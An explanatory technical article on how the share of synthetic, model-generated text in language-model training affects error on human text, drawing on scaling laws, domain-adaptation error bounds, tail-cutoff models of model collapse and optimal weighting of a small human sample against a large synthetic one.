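# Training language models on human-written and model-generated text: how the synthetic share affects error on human text

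## What is being mixed and how the error is measured

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text before it. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. For years, people wrote nearly all of that text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* that computing power has since grown much faster than the supply of good human text, and that training corpora now routinely include human documents rewritten by a model.

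A developer training a language model has a stock of human text and a second model, the generator, which can produce more text for the price of running it. The developer must choose what share of the training text should be synthetic to get the lowest possible error on human text. More text usually lowers error, which favours generating a lot of it. But the generator imitates human writing imperfectly, and a model trained on the generated text also learns its faults.

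### The mixture and the target

Write r for the synthetic fraction, the share of training tokens that a model generated. If human training text follows a probability distribution p_H and synthetic text follows p_S, then text drawn at random from the combined training set follows the mixture

p_r = (1 − r) · p_H + r · p_S

At r = 0 the training set is all human and at r = 1 it is all synthetic.

The formula leaves out the target distribution, p_T, which is the distribution of the text on which the developer measures the error. In practice, p_H and p_T are rarely the same, even though both are distributions of human text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, took their human training text from unfiltered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and measured error on Wikipedia articles and on 14 kinds of English text that included patents,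 film subtitles and court opinions. Roberts and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and tested on Paloma, a benchmark that Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) assembled from 546 domains, including Reddit forums, academic fields and programming languages.

The gap between the training corpus and the target text has a measurable effect on error. Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models, each on a different popular corpus, and held everything else fixed. For the models trained only on text from Common Crawl, error in some domains did not fall consistently during training. Even when raw web text is human-written, it can be a poor sample of the human text that a developer cares about. Web text is also no longer reliably human, so Roberts and colleagues kept only web archive files from before 2023 to limit the amount of model-written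 text in their "natural" corpus.

### Kinds of synthetic text

Most of the synthetic text in pretraining experiments consists of human documents that a model has been instructed to rewrite. Kang and colleagues used two styles, an encyclopedia-like article and a list of questions and answers, while Roberts and colleagues used mathematical expositions, FAQs, tables and tutorials. A rewrite takes its subject matter from the human document, though not always accurately. One of Kang and colleagues' published samples is based on a shop's page for a Porsche intercooler with "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". In the question-and-answer version, the answer to a question about the stock unit's cooling area is that it is 100% more than that of the stock unit. The shop's remark that the part "bolts in stock location" becomes a question about where to install the bolts.

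Freely generated text does not restate a source document. For their synthetic textbooks, Kang and colleagues had the generator draft a ten-chapter outline from a human-written web page and then write each chapter from the outline alone, so the page supplied little more than the topic. For example, the generator turned a page of baseball news into an outline for a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training.

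In another arrangement, people supply the inputs and a model supplies the labels. For example, the model may answer questions that people wrote or judge which of two answers is better. The inputs can match the target exactly, and any error is in the labels. Kang and colleagues say that model-generated instructions and preference judgements are well established in the training stages after pretraining.

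All these kinds of text differ from human writing for some of the same reasons, of which the sampling settings are the easiest to illustrate. Kang and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95. Suppose that in some context people continue with a common word 90% of the time and a rare word 10% of the time, and that the generator has learned these probabilities exactly. A temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales, which gives about 96% and 4%. Top-p sampling then keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total of 95%. The common word reaches that total alone, so the rare word never appears in this context in the synthetic text.

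Finite samples also lose rare material. A word that a generator would produce once in a million tokens is missing from about 37% of million-token samples. The generator was also trained on a finite sample, so it has gaps of its own. Style changes too, because the generators are usually models tuned to follow instructions, and they tend to write like assistants. For example, the encyclopedia version of the Porsche page ends by recommending the part as "an ideal choice", a recommendation the shop had not made.

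Kang and colleagues compared single-token frequencies and found that synthetic text covered a slightly narrower range than Common Crawl. Common Crawl was also the closest of their training sets to the test text by this measure, but it did not produce the best models. Single-token frequencies therefore capture only part of what makes training text useful.

### Cross-entropy, perplexity and bits per byte

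The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log q(token | preceding text) over the test text, where q is the model's probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A loss of 2.5 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity of e^2.5, or about 12. A model would have about the same loss if, at every step, it gave equal probability to 12 tokens that included the correct one.

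Loss per token depends on how a model's tokenizer cuts up the text, so many researchers convert it to bits per byte (BPB). *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

BPB = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss per token in nats) ÷ ln 2

The first factor varies a good deal. In the documents that *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) examines, a token covers from about 2.4 to 5.5 bytes. A loss of 2.5 nats per token is 1.50 BPB at 2.4 bytes per token and 0.66 BPB at 5.5.

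BPB makes models with different tokenizers only roughly comparable. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) found that even untrained models that give every token equal probability differed in BPB on English web text, with the best scores going to those with vocabularies of about 24,000 tokens. Among trained models with different tokenizers, they found only weak correlations between BPB and scores on four benchmarks, the strongest being −0.30. These problems matter less for the experiments on synthetic text, because Kang and colleagues and Roberts and colleagues each trained all their models with a single tokenizer. The weak correlations still mean that a drop in loss does not guarantee an equal gain on tasks. Kang and colleagues report loss per token on one set of texts and Roberts and colleagues report BPB on another, so their absolute figures cannot be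 compared directly.

### What the loss contains

Cross-entropy splits exactly into two parts. Add and subtract log p_T inside the average, and the loss of a model q on the target becomes

loss = entropy(p_T) + KL(p_T ‖ q)

The entropy is the uncertainty in the text itself. Several continuations are often possible, so even a predictor that knew all the true probabilities would have this loss. The KL divergence, the average of log(p_T / q) over text from the target, is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q matches the target. This term is the excess error, the error above the lowest that any predictor could reach. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues split the loss this way in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) to interpret the training curves of large models.

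In the two-word example, suppose the rare word makes up 10% of both the human corpus and the target but never appears in the synthetic text. A perfect learner with unlimited data reproduces the mixture, so at a synthetic share of r it gives the rare word a probability of 0.1 × (1 − r). Its excess error is 0.006 nats at r = 0.3, 0.021 at r = 0.5 and 0.144 at r = 0.9, compared with a target entropy of 0.325 nats. At r = 1 the excess error is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to a word that occurs in the target.

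If only the target changes, so that the rare word appears there 5% of the time, training on human text alone leaves an excess error of 0.017 nats. An even mixture of human and synthetic text gives the rare word exactly 5%, and the excess error falls to zero. The synthetic text is a very poor model of the target by itself, but adding it corrects a bias in the human corpus. Anyone who argues that synthetic text must do harm because it differs from human text therefore has to specify whether they mean the human training corpus or the target text.

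### The basic scaling law

Real models have limited size and limited data, and researchers describe the effect of both with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many training runs. The best-known form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

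L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. E, the irreducible loss, is what remains as N and D grow without limit. Hoffmann and colleagues identified it with the entropy of natural text.

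The data term has at least a partial explanation. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue that more data exposes correlations between tokens that are further apart, which lets a model use longer contexts. On their account, the exponent β depends on how fast these correlations fade with distance and how fast longer contexts reduce uncertainty about the next token. Their predictions matched training runs on Wikipedia text and on a corpus of GPT-written children's stories. Both rates depend on the text, so β may differ between human and synthetic corpora.

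E deserves more suspicion than its name invites. It is a fitted number, and nobody observes it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They obtained E = 1.82 where Hoffmann and colleagues had 1.69, and β = 0.37 where the original was 0.28. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early. For Chinchilla, the model of 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the refitted formula gives

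1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08 ≈ 1.97 nats per token

The two terms that scaling can reduce total 0.16 nats, and the correction moved E by 0.12. The form of the equation is also open to question. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that simply adding the size and data terms mispredicts the loss when a model is very large or very small for its data. Raising the sum to a fitted power cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Claims about which mixture has the lowest E extrapolate to infinite model size and data, and they depend on choices such as the form of the equation.

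Mixing also changes what E means. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates the irreducible loss with the loss of the best possible predictor, which holds when the training and test distributions are the same. When the training text follows p_r and the test text follows p_T, unlimited model size and data reduce the loss only to entropy(p_T) + KL(p_T ‖ p_r), so the fitted E includes both terms. Scaling at the same mixture cannot reduce E, but changing the mixture might, which is why Roberts and colleagues make E a function of r.

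### Share, weight and rounds

The share of synthetic text in a data set need not equal its influence on training. A developer can minimise

(1 − w) × (average loss on human text) + w × (average loss on synthetic text)

with any synthetic weight w between 0 and 1. When every token counts equally, w = r. With one billion human tokens and nine billion synthetic ones, r is 0.9, but counting each human token nine times brings w down to 0.5. Running through the human text nine times has the same effect on the average. A perfect learner with unlimited data would then reproduce the mixture with w in place of r, so the weight sets the distribution at which training aims. It adds no new human text, however, and a heavily weighted small sample brings its own accidents into the model.

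The number of training rounds also matters. In a single round, a developer trains one model on a mixture, as Kang and colleagues did. In repeated rounds, each model generates some of the next model's training text, and errors can build up. Researchers use "model collapse" for damage in either case, so a finding about model collapse in one case may not apply to the other.

Three quantities recur in all the cases that follow. Sampling error comes from having too little text, and it shrinks as tokens accumulate, whether people or models wrote them. Mismatch is the divergence between the target and the training mixture, and adding more text from the same mixture does not reduce it. The third quantity is the resources used to obtain text. Roberts and colleagues estimate the arithmetic operations needed to train on a mixture that contains rewrites as 6ND + 4·N_g·r·D, where N_g is the number of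 parameters in the generator. The second term covers processing each source document and writing a version of equal length. If the generator and the trained model are the same size, a synthetic fraction r of 30% adds 20% to the training compute, and a fully synthetic corpus adds 67%. Kang and colleagues left the compute for rewriting out of their comparison, so the shares they recommend assume that rewriting adds none.

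## Error bounds from the synthetic share and the distance between the two kinds of text

An error bound is a ceiling that follows by proof from stated assumptions, without training any model. The simplest one for mixed text needs only the synthetic fraction. Suppose that the human corpus is itself the target and that the model reproduces the mixture p_r exactly. Because r · p_S(x) is never negative,

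p_r(x) ≥ (1 − r) · p_H(x) for every x

KL(p_H ‖ p_r) = average of log(p_H / p_r) over human text ≤ −log(1 − r)

The excess error is therefore at most 0.010 nats at r = 0.01, 0.405 at r = 1/3 and 2.303 at r = 0.9, however bad the synthetic text is. At r = 1 there is no finite limit. The excess error reaches its limit when the generator never produces anything that people write, because the model then assigns a share r of its probability to text that never occurs in human writing.

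Milder faults add far less error than the ceiling allows. The missing word in the earlier two-word example added 0.144 nats at r = 0.9, a sixteenth of the ceiling. The ceiling is also high compared with the reductions in loss that developers compete for. In the refitted formula for Chinchilla, more parameters or data could remove only 0.16 nats of the loss, and the ceiling, −log(1 − r), exceeds that at a synthetic fraction of 15%.

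If x is a whole document and r is the synthetic share of documents, the ceiling of −log(1 − r) applies to the whole document. At r = 0.9, mixing adds at most 2.3 nats to a perfect learner's loss on a human document, or 0.0023 nats per token if the document has 1,000 tokens. The opening sentences usually show whether a document is human-written or synthetic, and the learner can predict the rest accordingly. The penalty can be near −log(1 − r) on every token only if the preceding text gives no clue to its source. If mixing at this share adds much more than 2.3 nats per document to a real model's loss, the excess must come from limited model size or limited data.

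The argument also applies to a target distribution p_T that differs from the human corpus. The excess error is then at most KL(p_T ‖ p_H) − log(1 − r), and also at most KL(p_T ‖ p_S) − log r.

### Two sources and a finite sample

Real learners have finite samples and do not reproduce the mixture exactly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the error of a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers and learns from two sources, one plentiful and one that matches the target. Take synthetic examples as the plentiful source and human examples as the target. Without the logarithms, some constant factors and an allowance for estimating the discrepancy, their bound for n training examples is roughly

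target error ≤ best achievable + √[(1 − w)²/(1 − r) + w²/r] · √(d/n) + 2w · (½ · disc + λ)

"Best achievable" is the lowest target error of any classifier in the class, such as all linear classifiers. The middle term is sampling error, where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures the capacity of the class as the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. The first square root equals 1 when every example counts equally (w = r) and grows as w moves away from r. With r = 0.9, cutting the synthetic weight to 0.5 multiplies the sampling error by 1.67, and ignoring the synthetic examples multiplies it by 3.16.

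The last term accounts for the mismatch between synthetic and human data. It is proportional to w and does not shrink as n grows. λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on both kinds of data. If λ is large, no classifier does well on both, and the synthetic examples provide little information about the target.

The discrepancy, disc, measures how far apart the two kinds of input are. An obvious choice is the variation distance, twice the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. It is impossible to estimate reliably from samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that no classifier in the class could act on. Ben-David and colleagues therefore considered only sets on which two classifiers of the class disagree. In practice they used a simpler stand-in. They labelled the examples by source, trained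 a classifier to tell the sources apart, and computed

2 × (1 − the sum of its two error rates)

A classifier that can only guess whether text is human-written or model-generated gives a distance of 0, and one that never errs gives 2. An error rate of 10% on each source gives 1.6. This estimate can be smaller than the discrepancy in the theorem, so the true error may exceed a bound computed from it.

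The discrepancy can also overstate the practical danger. If a detector could recognise synthetic text by its tone, the discrepancy would be close to 2 even if tone had no bearing on the task. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, examined the gap between the worst case and the usual one with images. Four image generators recreated photographs of big cats and bears from captions, 32,200 images in all, and a neural network could tell them from the originals almost perfectly. The researchers trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real ones with inverted labels. Its error was about 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones, a failure that a test on generated images alone would not have exposed.

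Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs on generated images only. For one generator, the error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in error on real ones. They attribute this relationship to the tendencies of neural networks, since the data alone cannot explain it.

Any human share in the training distribution also limits the worst-case error on human text. Human examples make up 1 − r of the mixture, so the average error on them is at most 1/(1 − r) times the average over the whole mixture. At r = 0.9, a classifier with 0.5% error on the mixture can have at most 5% error on human examples.

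In the two-source bound, a w near r keeps sampling error low, while a w near zero keeps mismatch low. The next section covers the best compromise. Ben-David and colleagues also found that once the human sample reaches d/A² examples, where A is the total mismatch in the last bracket, the bound is lowest at w = 0, even with an infinite supply of synthetic examples. Beyond that threshold, the bias from synthetic examples is always larger than the sampling error they could remove. With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 human examples.

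These values of d and A are close to those in the researchers' own test, in which linear classifiers sorted Amazon clothing reviews into positive and negative with the help of reviews of other products. Error varied with w much as the bound did. Reviews of more distant products did more harm, and the w that minimised the bound gave low error. The bounds were useless as numerical forecasts. The distance term alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss, when the second source was reviews of books or DVDs.

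### A bound for neural networks

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, adapted this kind of bound to neural networks trained by gradient descent on a mixture of human and synthetic data. They write π for the human share. In terms of r, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ, their Theorem 1 is

target error ≤ (1 − r) · L_H + r · L_S
+ (1 − r) · disc(T, H) + r · disc(T, S)
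+ 2B · √(ŷᵀ Θ₀⁻¹ ŷ / n)
+ √(2 · max(r, 1 − r) · log(8/δ) / n) + ε

L_H and L_S are the training losses on the human and the synthetic examples. Each discrepancy is the largest gap, over a class of functions, between a function's average on a training sample and its average on the test sample. B is an upper bound on the size of the network's gradients. ε consists of the errors of the best joint predictor and terms that shrink as the network gets wider and the samples get larger.

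The third line contains the neural tangent kernel, Θ₀, a table with an entry for every pair of training examples. Each entry measures how far a small training step on one example would move the untrained network's output on the other. ŷ lists the corrections that the outputs need. For example, with two training examples, the table might have 1 for each example with itself and 0.9 for the pair. If both outputs must rise by 1, ŷᵀ Θ₀⁻¹ ŷ is about 1.05, because a step that helps one also helps the other. If one must rise by 1 and the other fall by 1, the term is 20, because each step undoes most of the other. The term is therefore large when pairs of examples with high entries need opposite corrections.

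The sample-size term stays the same if the human and synthetic shares are swapped. It is lowest at r = 1/2 and only 1.4 times higher at either extreme. Any advantage for human text must therefore come from the other terms, mainly r · disc(T, S).

The theorem's setting differs from that of language models in several ways. The theorem holds for networks whose layers exceed some width, which Wang and colleagues do not specify, and it assumes that the kernel of the untrained network describes the whole of training. The network has a single output between 0 and 1, and the loss, half the squared error, cannot exceed 1/2. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and it was infinite at r = 1 in the two-word example.

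The proof also has a gap. It estimates the discrepancies with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a function chosen before anyone sees the data, but then uses the data to pick the worst function in the class. Ben-David and colleagues account for this step by adding a term that grows with the capacity of the class, but Wang and colleagues include no such term.

A more serious limitation for choosing r is that the theorem measures each corpus's distance from the target separately, then adds the two in proportion to their shares. In the earlier example, a word makes up 10% of the human corpus, none of the synthetic text and 5% of the target. Each corpus is off by 0.05, so the weighted sum is 0.05 at every r, even though an equal mixture matches the target exactly. For several sources, Ben-David and colleagues proved a second bound that uses the distance from the target to the mixture, which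 they note can be much tighter when a mixture resembles the target better than any one source does.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) take a similar view in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*. They bound target error by the errors on the training sources plus the target's distance from the nearest mixture of those sources. In one experiment, they trained networks on upright images and images rotated by 60 degrees. More training data steadily lowered the error on slightly rotated images, but the error on heavily rotated images sometimes rose. For human and synthetic text, changing r only moves the training distribution along the line between p_H and p_S. If the target lies far from that line, no value of r brings the training distribution close to it.

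### Rare knowledge and the cut-off

A single distance does not show what the synthetic text is missing. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a simplified model in which synthetic text's only fault is leaving out rare things. Wang and colleagues later based their account of three training phases on this model.

Suppose facts are ranked by frequency, and the fact of rank i appears in human data with probability p_i proportional to i^(−β), for some β above 1. Word frequencies follow a similar power law. Synthetic data contains only the k most common facts, in the same proportions. The cut-off may come from top-p sampling or from the generator's finite training set, since n₀ samples include facts only up to a rank of about n₀^(1/β). The learner purely memorises, so it answers correctly about a fact exactly when the fact occurred at least once in its n training samples.

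If q_i is the frequency of fact i in the training mixture, the chance of missing it in n samples is (1 − q_i)^n, and the expected error on human data is

Σ p_i · (1 − q_i)^n

With human data alone, the learner has probably seen the facts up to a rank of about n^(1/β), and the combined frequency of the rest falls as n^(−(1 − 1/β)). With synthetic data alone, the error stops falling at about k^(−(β − 1)), which is the combined frequency of the facts beyond the cut-off.

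In a mixture, common facts appear in both kinds of text, but facts beyond rank k appear only in the human share, at a rate of (1 − r) · p_i. The curve therefore has two breakpoints. The learner has covered the facts in the synthetic data by about k^β samples, and it starts to see many of the others only after about k^β/(1 − r) samples.

For k = 10,000, β = 1.5 and r = 0.9, k^β is 1 million and k^β/(1 − r) is 10 million. These are only orders of magnitude, because when the frequencies are scaled to add up to one, fact number 10,000 appears about once in 2.6 million human samples. Evaluating the sum gives the following errors.

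| Training samples | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 million | 0.94% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 million | 0.44% | 0.70% | 0.77% |
| 100 million | 0.20% | 0.44% | 0.77% |
| 1 billion | 0.09% | 0.20% | 0.77% |

Up to about a million samples, adding a synthetic sample reduces the error nearly as much as adding a human one. A developer with 100,000 human samples who adds 900,000 synthetic ones cuts the error from 2.0% to 1.0%. In much larger datasets, synthetic samples no longer reduce the error. A billion samples at r = 0.9 give the same error as the 100 million human samples among them would give alone. The same synthetic share can therefore reduce the error substantially or just waste computing power, depending on how much human data there is relative to k^β.

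In this model, adding synthetic data to a fixed human sample never does harm, because every synthetic fact is correct and the learner has unlimited memory. Dohmatob and colleagues also considered adding human data about rare facts only. This data removes the floor if it starts at the cut-off rank. If it starts at twice the cut-off rank, the facts in between stay missing and a floor remains.

The error floor also depends on the sharp cut-off. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 keeps the rare facts but raises an exponent of 1.5 to about 2.1. The error of a learner trained only on such data has no floor, but it falls as n^(−0.23), more slowly than the n^(−0.33) rate for human data.

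### The constant in the third phase

Wang and colleagues call the three stretches of the curve rapid learning, plateau and tail learning. Their learner is less perfect than the memoriser. It answers correctly with probability a · i^(−α) about a fact it has seen and b · i^(−γ) about one it has not. For the third phase, they give the error, up to constant factors, as

a · [(1 − r)n]^((1 − α − β)/β) − b · [(1 − r)n]^((1 − γ − β)/β) + k^(1 − β)

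The formula does not fit their claim that performance improves significantly in this phase. Its last term does not depend on n, and in the worked example this term is 0.01. When the phase begins, (1 − r)n is about k^β, so the first term is already no larger than k^(1 − β), and it shrinks from then on. Ignoring hidden constant factors, the total error could at most halve, and would then stay at 1%. Dohmatob and colleagues' result for the same mixture has no such constant, and the error keeps falling towards zero, as in the middle column of the table.

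The constant comes from a step in the proof that counts some facts twice. Wang and colleagues first compute the expected error on human data directly, and this sum already includes the facts beyond rank k. They then add the discrepancy between the training mixture and the human data, which counts those facts again. The extra term would be harmless in an upper bound, but they present the result as the error's actual order of magnitude. The breakpoints do not depend on this step.

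Their final formula also omits a constant that appears in their calculation, which is the error on facts that the learner has seen but still gets wrong. In their simulation, β is 1.5 and the learner gets fact i right with probability i^(−0.5) after seeing it. That alone leaves an error of 37% with unlimited data. This error is the same at every r, so it is unrelated to synthetic data.

In the model, each fact has one right answer, so a single human example is enough to settle it, however many synthetic examples there are. But in real text, several next words are usually possible, and the learner must get their proportions right. For this reason, Dohmatob and colleagues say that their result on mixtures cannot hold in its pure form for probabilistic text, where the distance between the training and test distributions sets a lower limit on the error. When they simulated learners that predict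 each token from the previous one, the plateau blurred into an S-shaped curve.

### Tests on arithmetic, images and text

The clearest support comes from arithmetic, where answers are fixed. Dohmatob and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. A model trained on 300 million correct examples, with numbers written in base 1000, could recognise 22 of the divisors up to 100. For the others, it gave a smaller divisor that it had learned. The researchers then used this model to label training data for new ones.

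After 60 million examples, models trained on the generator's answers recognised 22 divisors and models trained on correct answers only 13, perhaps because the generator's answers had removed the hard cases. After a billion examples, the first group still recognised 22 and the second recognised 33. When the two kinds of answers were mixed, models took longer to learn a divisor the generator didn't recognise as r rose. They needed about 465 million examples with only correct answers, 560 million at r = 0.09 and 790 million at r = 0.27. At r = 0.5 only two of ten models learned one, and at r = 0.73 none did before the experiment ended, at about 3 billion examples in most runs. In another number base, however, models at r = 0.09 were faster than those with no synthetic data, so a higher r does not always mean a longer delay.

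Wang and colleagues looked for the three phases in image classification. They treated the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, as 100 facts with frequencies proportional to i^(−2). Their "synthetic" images were photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar effects, and they included none for the 30 rarest classes. With k = 70 and r = 0.9375, the breakpoints should lie near 4,900 and 78,400 samples. As predicted, accuracy on the common classes rose first, improvement then slowed, and accuracy on the rare classes rose later. The experiment supports the argument that a cut-off leads to three phases. However, the researchers imposed the cut-off themselves and did not use a generative model, so the result is no evidence that language models produce text with a cut-off.

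For text, the main test is Dohmatob and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They cut Wikipedia articles into about 2.2 million passages of 128 tokens and fine-tuned (further trained) the model to predict the last 32 tokens of each passage from the first 96. The fine-tuned model then generated new endings, with top-p and temperature both set to 0.9, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama-2-7B on them. They repeated this for several generations and scored every model on human-written endings.

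Adding more data helped less when all the endings were synthetic than when they were human-written, and the second generation of synthetic endings was much less useful than the first. Mixing in 2% original data at each stage greatly reduced the damage, and the loss curve flattened, then fell again. Dohmatob and colleagues saw a similar curve with 10% original data.

The curve has the predicted shape, but the researchers did not measure k or β for the text, so they could not check where the breakpoints should fall. The model had also been trained on a great deal of human text before the experiment, and every synthetic ending followed a human-written opening. A model trained from scratch on 98% synthetic text might behave quite differently.

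The cut-off model also suits text written freely from a topic better than it suits rewrites. A generator writing from a topic can leave out content to which it assigns low probability, but a rewrite has a fair chance of keeping a rare fact from its source document, as it did with the Porsche intercooler. For rewrites, k may be very large for facts and small for style, which a model with a single k cannot represent.

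### Ranking and prediction

Later bounds use other distances. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) characterises the best ratio of real to synthetic data using a bound based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) depends on how differently a model responds to real and synthetic examples and on how stable its predictions are when those examples change slightly. Odunlami and colleagues proved that even when the Wasserstein distance between synthetic and real data is tiny, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on the synthetic data and nearly always wrong on the real data. A small distance does guarantee similar performance on both if the classifier's output cannot change abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

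Because such bounds are so loose in absolute terms, their main practical use is to rank candidate training sets. Wang and colleagues turned their theorem into a score, with fitted weights on its terms, and compared the score's rankings with the performance of four small language models after training on each set. For sentiment classification, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.96. For mathematical reasoning, with 100 candidate sets, it was between 0.11 and 0.44. For instruction following, it was 1.00 with three of the models and −0.21 with the fourth, but there were only four sets, which a random ranking would put in the right order one time in 24.

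Even the good results are hard to interpret. The ten sentiment sets were the same size, and their human share ranged from zero to 64%. Ranking them by human share alone might have worked just as well, but Wang and colleagues do not report that comparison. Distance to the test data can also mislead when the sets differ in other ways, as Kang and colleagues' comparison of word frequencies showed.

To choose r for a language model, a developer would need to predict differences in loss of a few hundredths of a nat. None of these bounds is nearly that precise. Tightening them would require quantities such as the error of the best joint predictor or the rank at which a generator's knowledge ends, which are hard to measure without training models on the mixtures in question.

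## Weighting a small human sample against a large synthetic one

In some simple learning problems the error has an exact formula, so we can calculate the best share and weight of synthetic data. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, analysed several such problems and then tested whether one general formula also describes other learners. Their term "surrogate data" covers any data from outside the target distribution, whether a model generated it or people collected it in other circumstances. They minimise the weighted loss introduced earlier, with w as the weight on surrogate data, which statisticians call weighted empirical risk minimisation. In all their problems the human sample comes from the target distribution.

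### Estimating a mean

Suppose each human example is a list of d numbers, each scattered around its own unknown mean with variance 1. A learner has n human examples and must estimate the d means. It also has m synthetic examples with the same variance but different means, and the squared distance between the two sets of means is Δ². The error is the expected squared distance between the estimate and the true human means.

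The average of the human examples has an error of d/n, because averaging n values cuts the variance of each number to 1/n. If the learner pools all the examples and counts them equally, the average moves a fraction r of the way towards the synthetic means, and

error = r²Δ² + d/(n + m)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. For a fixed human sample, n + m equals n/(1 − r), so the same error is

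r²Δ² + (1 − r) · d/n

As r rises, the variance falls linearly and the squared bias grows as r², so the first few synthetic examples help even when the gap is large. The error is lowest at r = d/(2nΔ²), or keeps falling until r = 1 if that value is 1 or more.

With d = 100 and n = 100, human data alone gives an error of 1.0. If the learner also has 900 synthetic examples and Δ² is 2, pooling all the data gives an error of 1.72, which is worse than using no synthetic data. Using only 33 of the synthetic examples (r = 0.25) gives 0.875.

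The learner can do better by keeping all 900 and giving them less weight. If it averages each source separately and combines the two averages with a synthetic weight of w,

error = w²(Δ² + d/m) + (1 − w)² · d/n

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

w* = (d/n) / (Δ² + d/m + d/n)

For Δ² = 2, w* is 0.32 and the error is 0.679. The table shows how the result changes with the gap.

| Δ² | Error, pooling everything | Best weight w* | Error at w* | Human examples that would help as much |
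|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.90 | 0.100 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.62 | 0.379 | 164 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.32 | 0.679 | 47 |
| 10 | 8.20 | 0.09 | 0.910 | 10 |

The last column comes from substituting w* into the error, which shows that the synthetic sample reduces error as much as d/(Δ² + d/m) extra human examples would. Generating more text raises this number toward a limit of d/Δ². At Δ² = 0.5, the 900 synthetic examples are equivalent to 164 human ones, and an unlimited supply would be equivalent to 200.

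Counting every example equally (w = r) is best only when there is no gap. The weight need not be exact. The error is a parabola in w with its minimum at w*, so any weight between zero and 2w* gives a lower error than human data alone. For Δ² = 2, that range extends to 0.64, and missing the best weight by 0.1 adds only 0.03 to the error.

### Why the best weight always helps

Raising w slightly from 0 lowers the variance in proportion to w but adds squared bias in proportion to w². A small enough positive weight therefore reduces the error, however large Δ² is. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the mismatch term grows in proportion to w, so the best weight can be exactly zero.

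The squared version is probably the better guide for language models, because excess cross-entropy is roughly quadratic near its minimum. Jain and colleagues proved that the same arithmetic holds approximately for a broad class of smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, provided the samples are large. At the best weight, the reciprocal of the excess error equals the sum of the reciprocals of the excess errors from training on each source alone.

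The best weight depends on Δ², which the learner does not know. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein showed that, with three or more means to estimate, pulling the sample averages towards any fixed point lowers the expected total error, even when the learner sets the strength of the pull from the sample, without knowing Δ². The result is known as Stein's paradox because the fixed point can be unrelated to the data. The mean of an unlimited synthetic sample can serve as this point. With Δ² = 2, a rule that Stein later published with Willard James gives an error of about 0.68, compared with 0.67 for the ideal weight.

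Pulling an estimate from a small human sample towards a fixed point helps because the estimate varies widely around the truth and the fixed point does not vary. Synthetic data used this way acts as a regulariser, which makes a model more stable but adds some bias. The usual regulariser in linear models is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero.

Jain and colleagues tested this weighting in simulated ridge regression with 500 coefficients, 1,000 target examples and a noise variance of 1. The true coefficient vectors for the target and surrogate data each had length 1 and were either 30 or 90 degrees apart. At 90 degrees, the surrogate data carries no information about the target. Adding it at a suitable weight still lowered the error on target data at that angle when the ridge penalty was close to zero. The theoretical curves matched the simulations closely.

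The standard formulas for ridge regression give an excess error of about 1.0 here for target data alone. Adding unlimited surrogate data at the best weight lowers the error to about 0.18 at 30 degrees and 0.56 at 90 degrees, where the surrogate data is unrelated to the target. An ordinary ridge penalty of the right strength lowers it to 0.41 without any surrogate data, so unrelated data is a poor substitute for regularisation.

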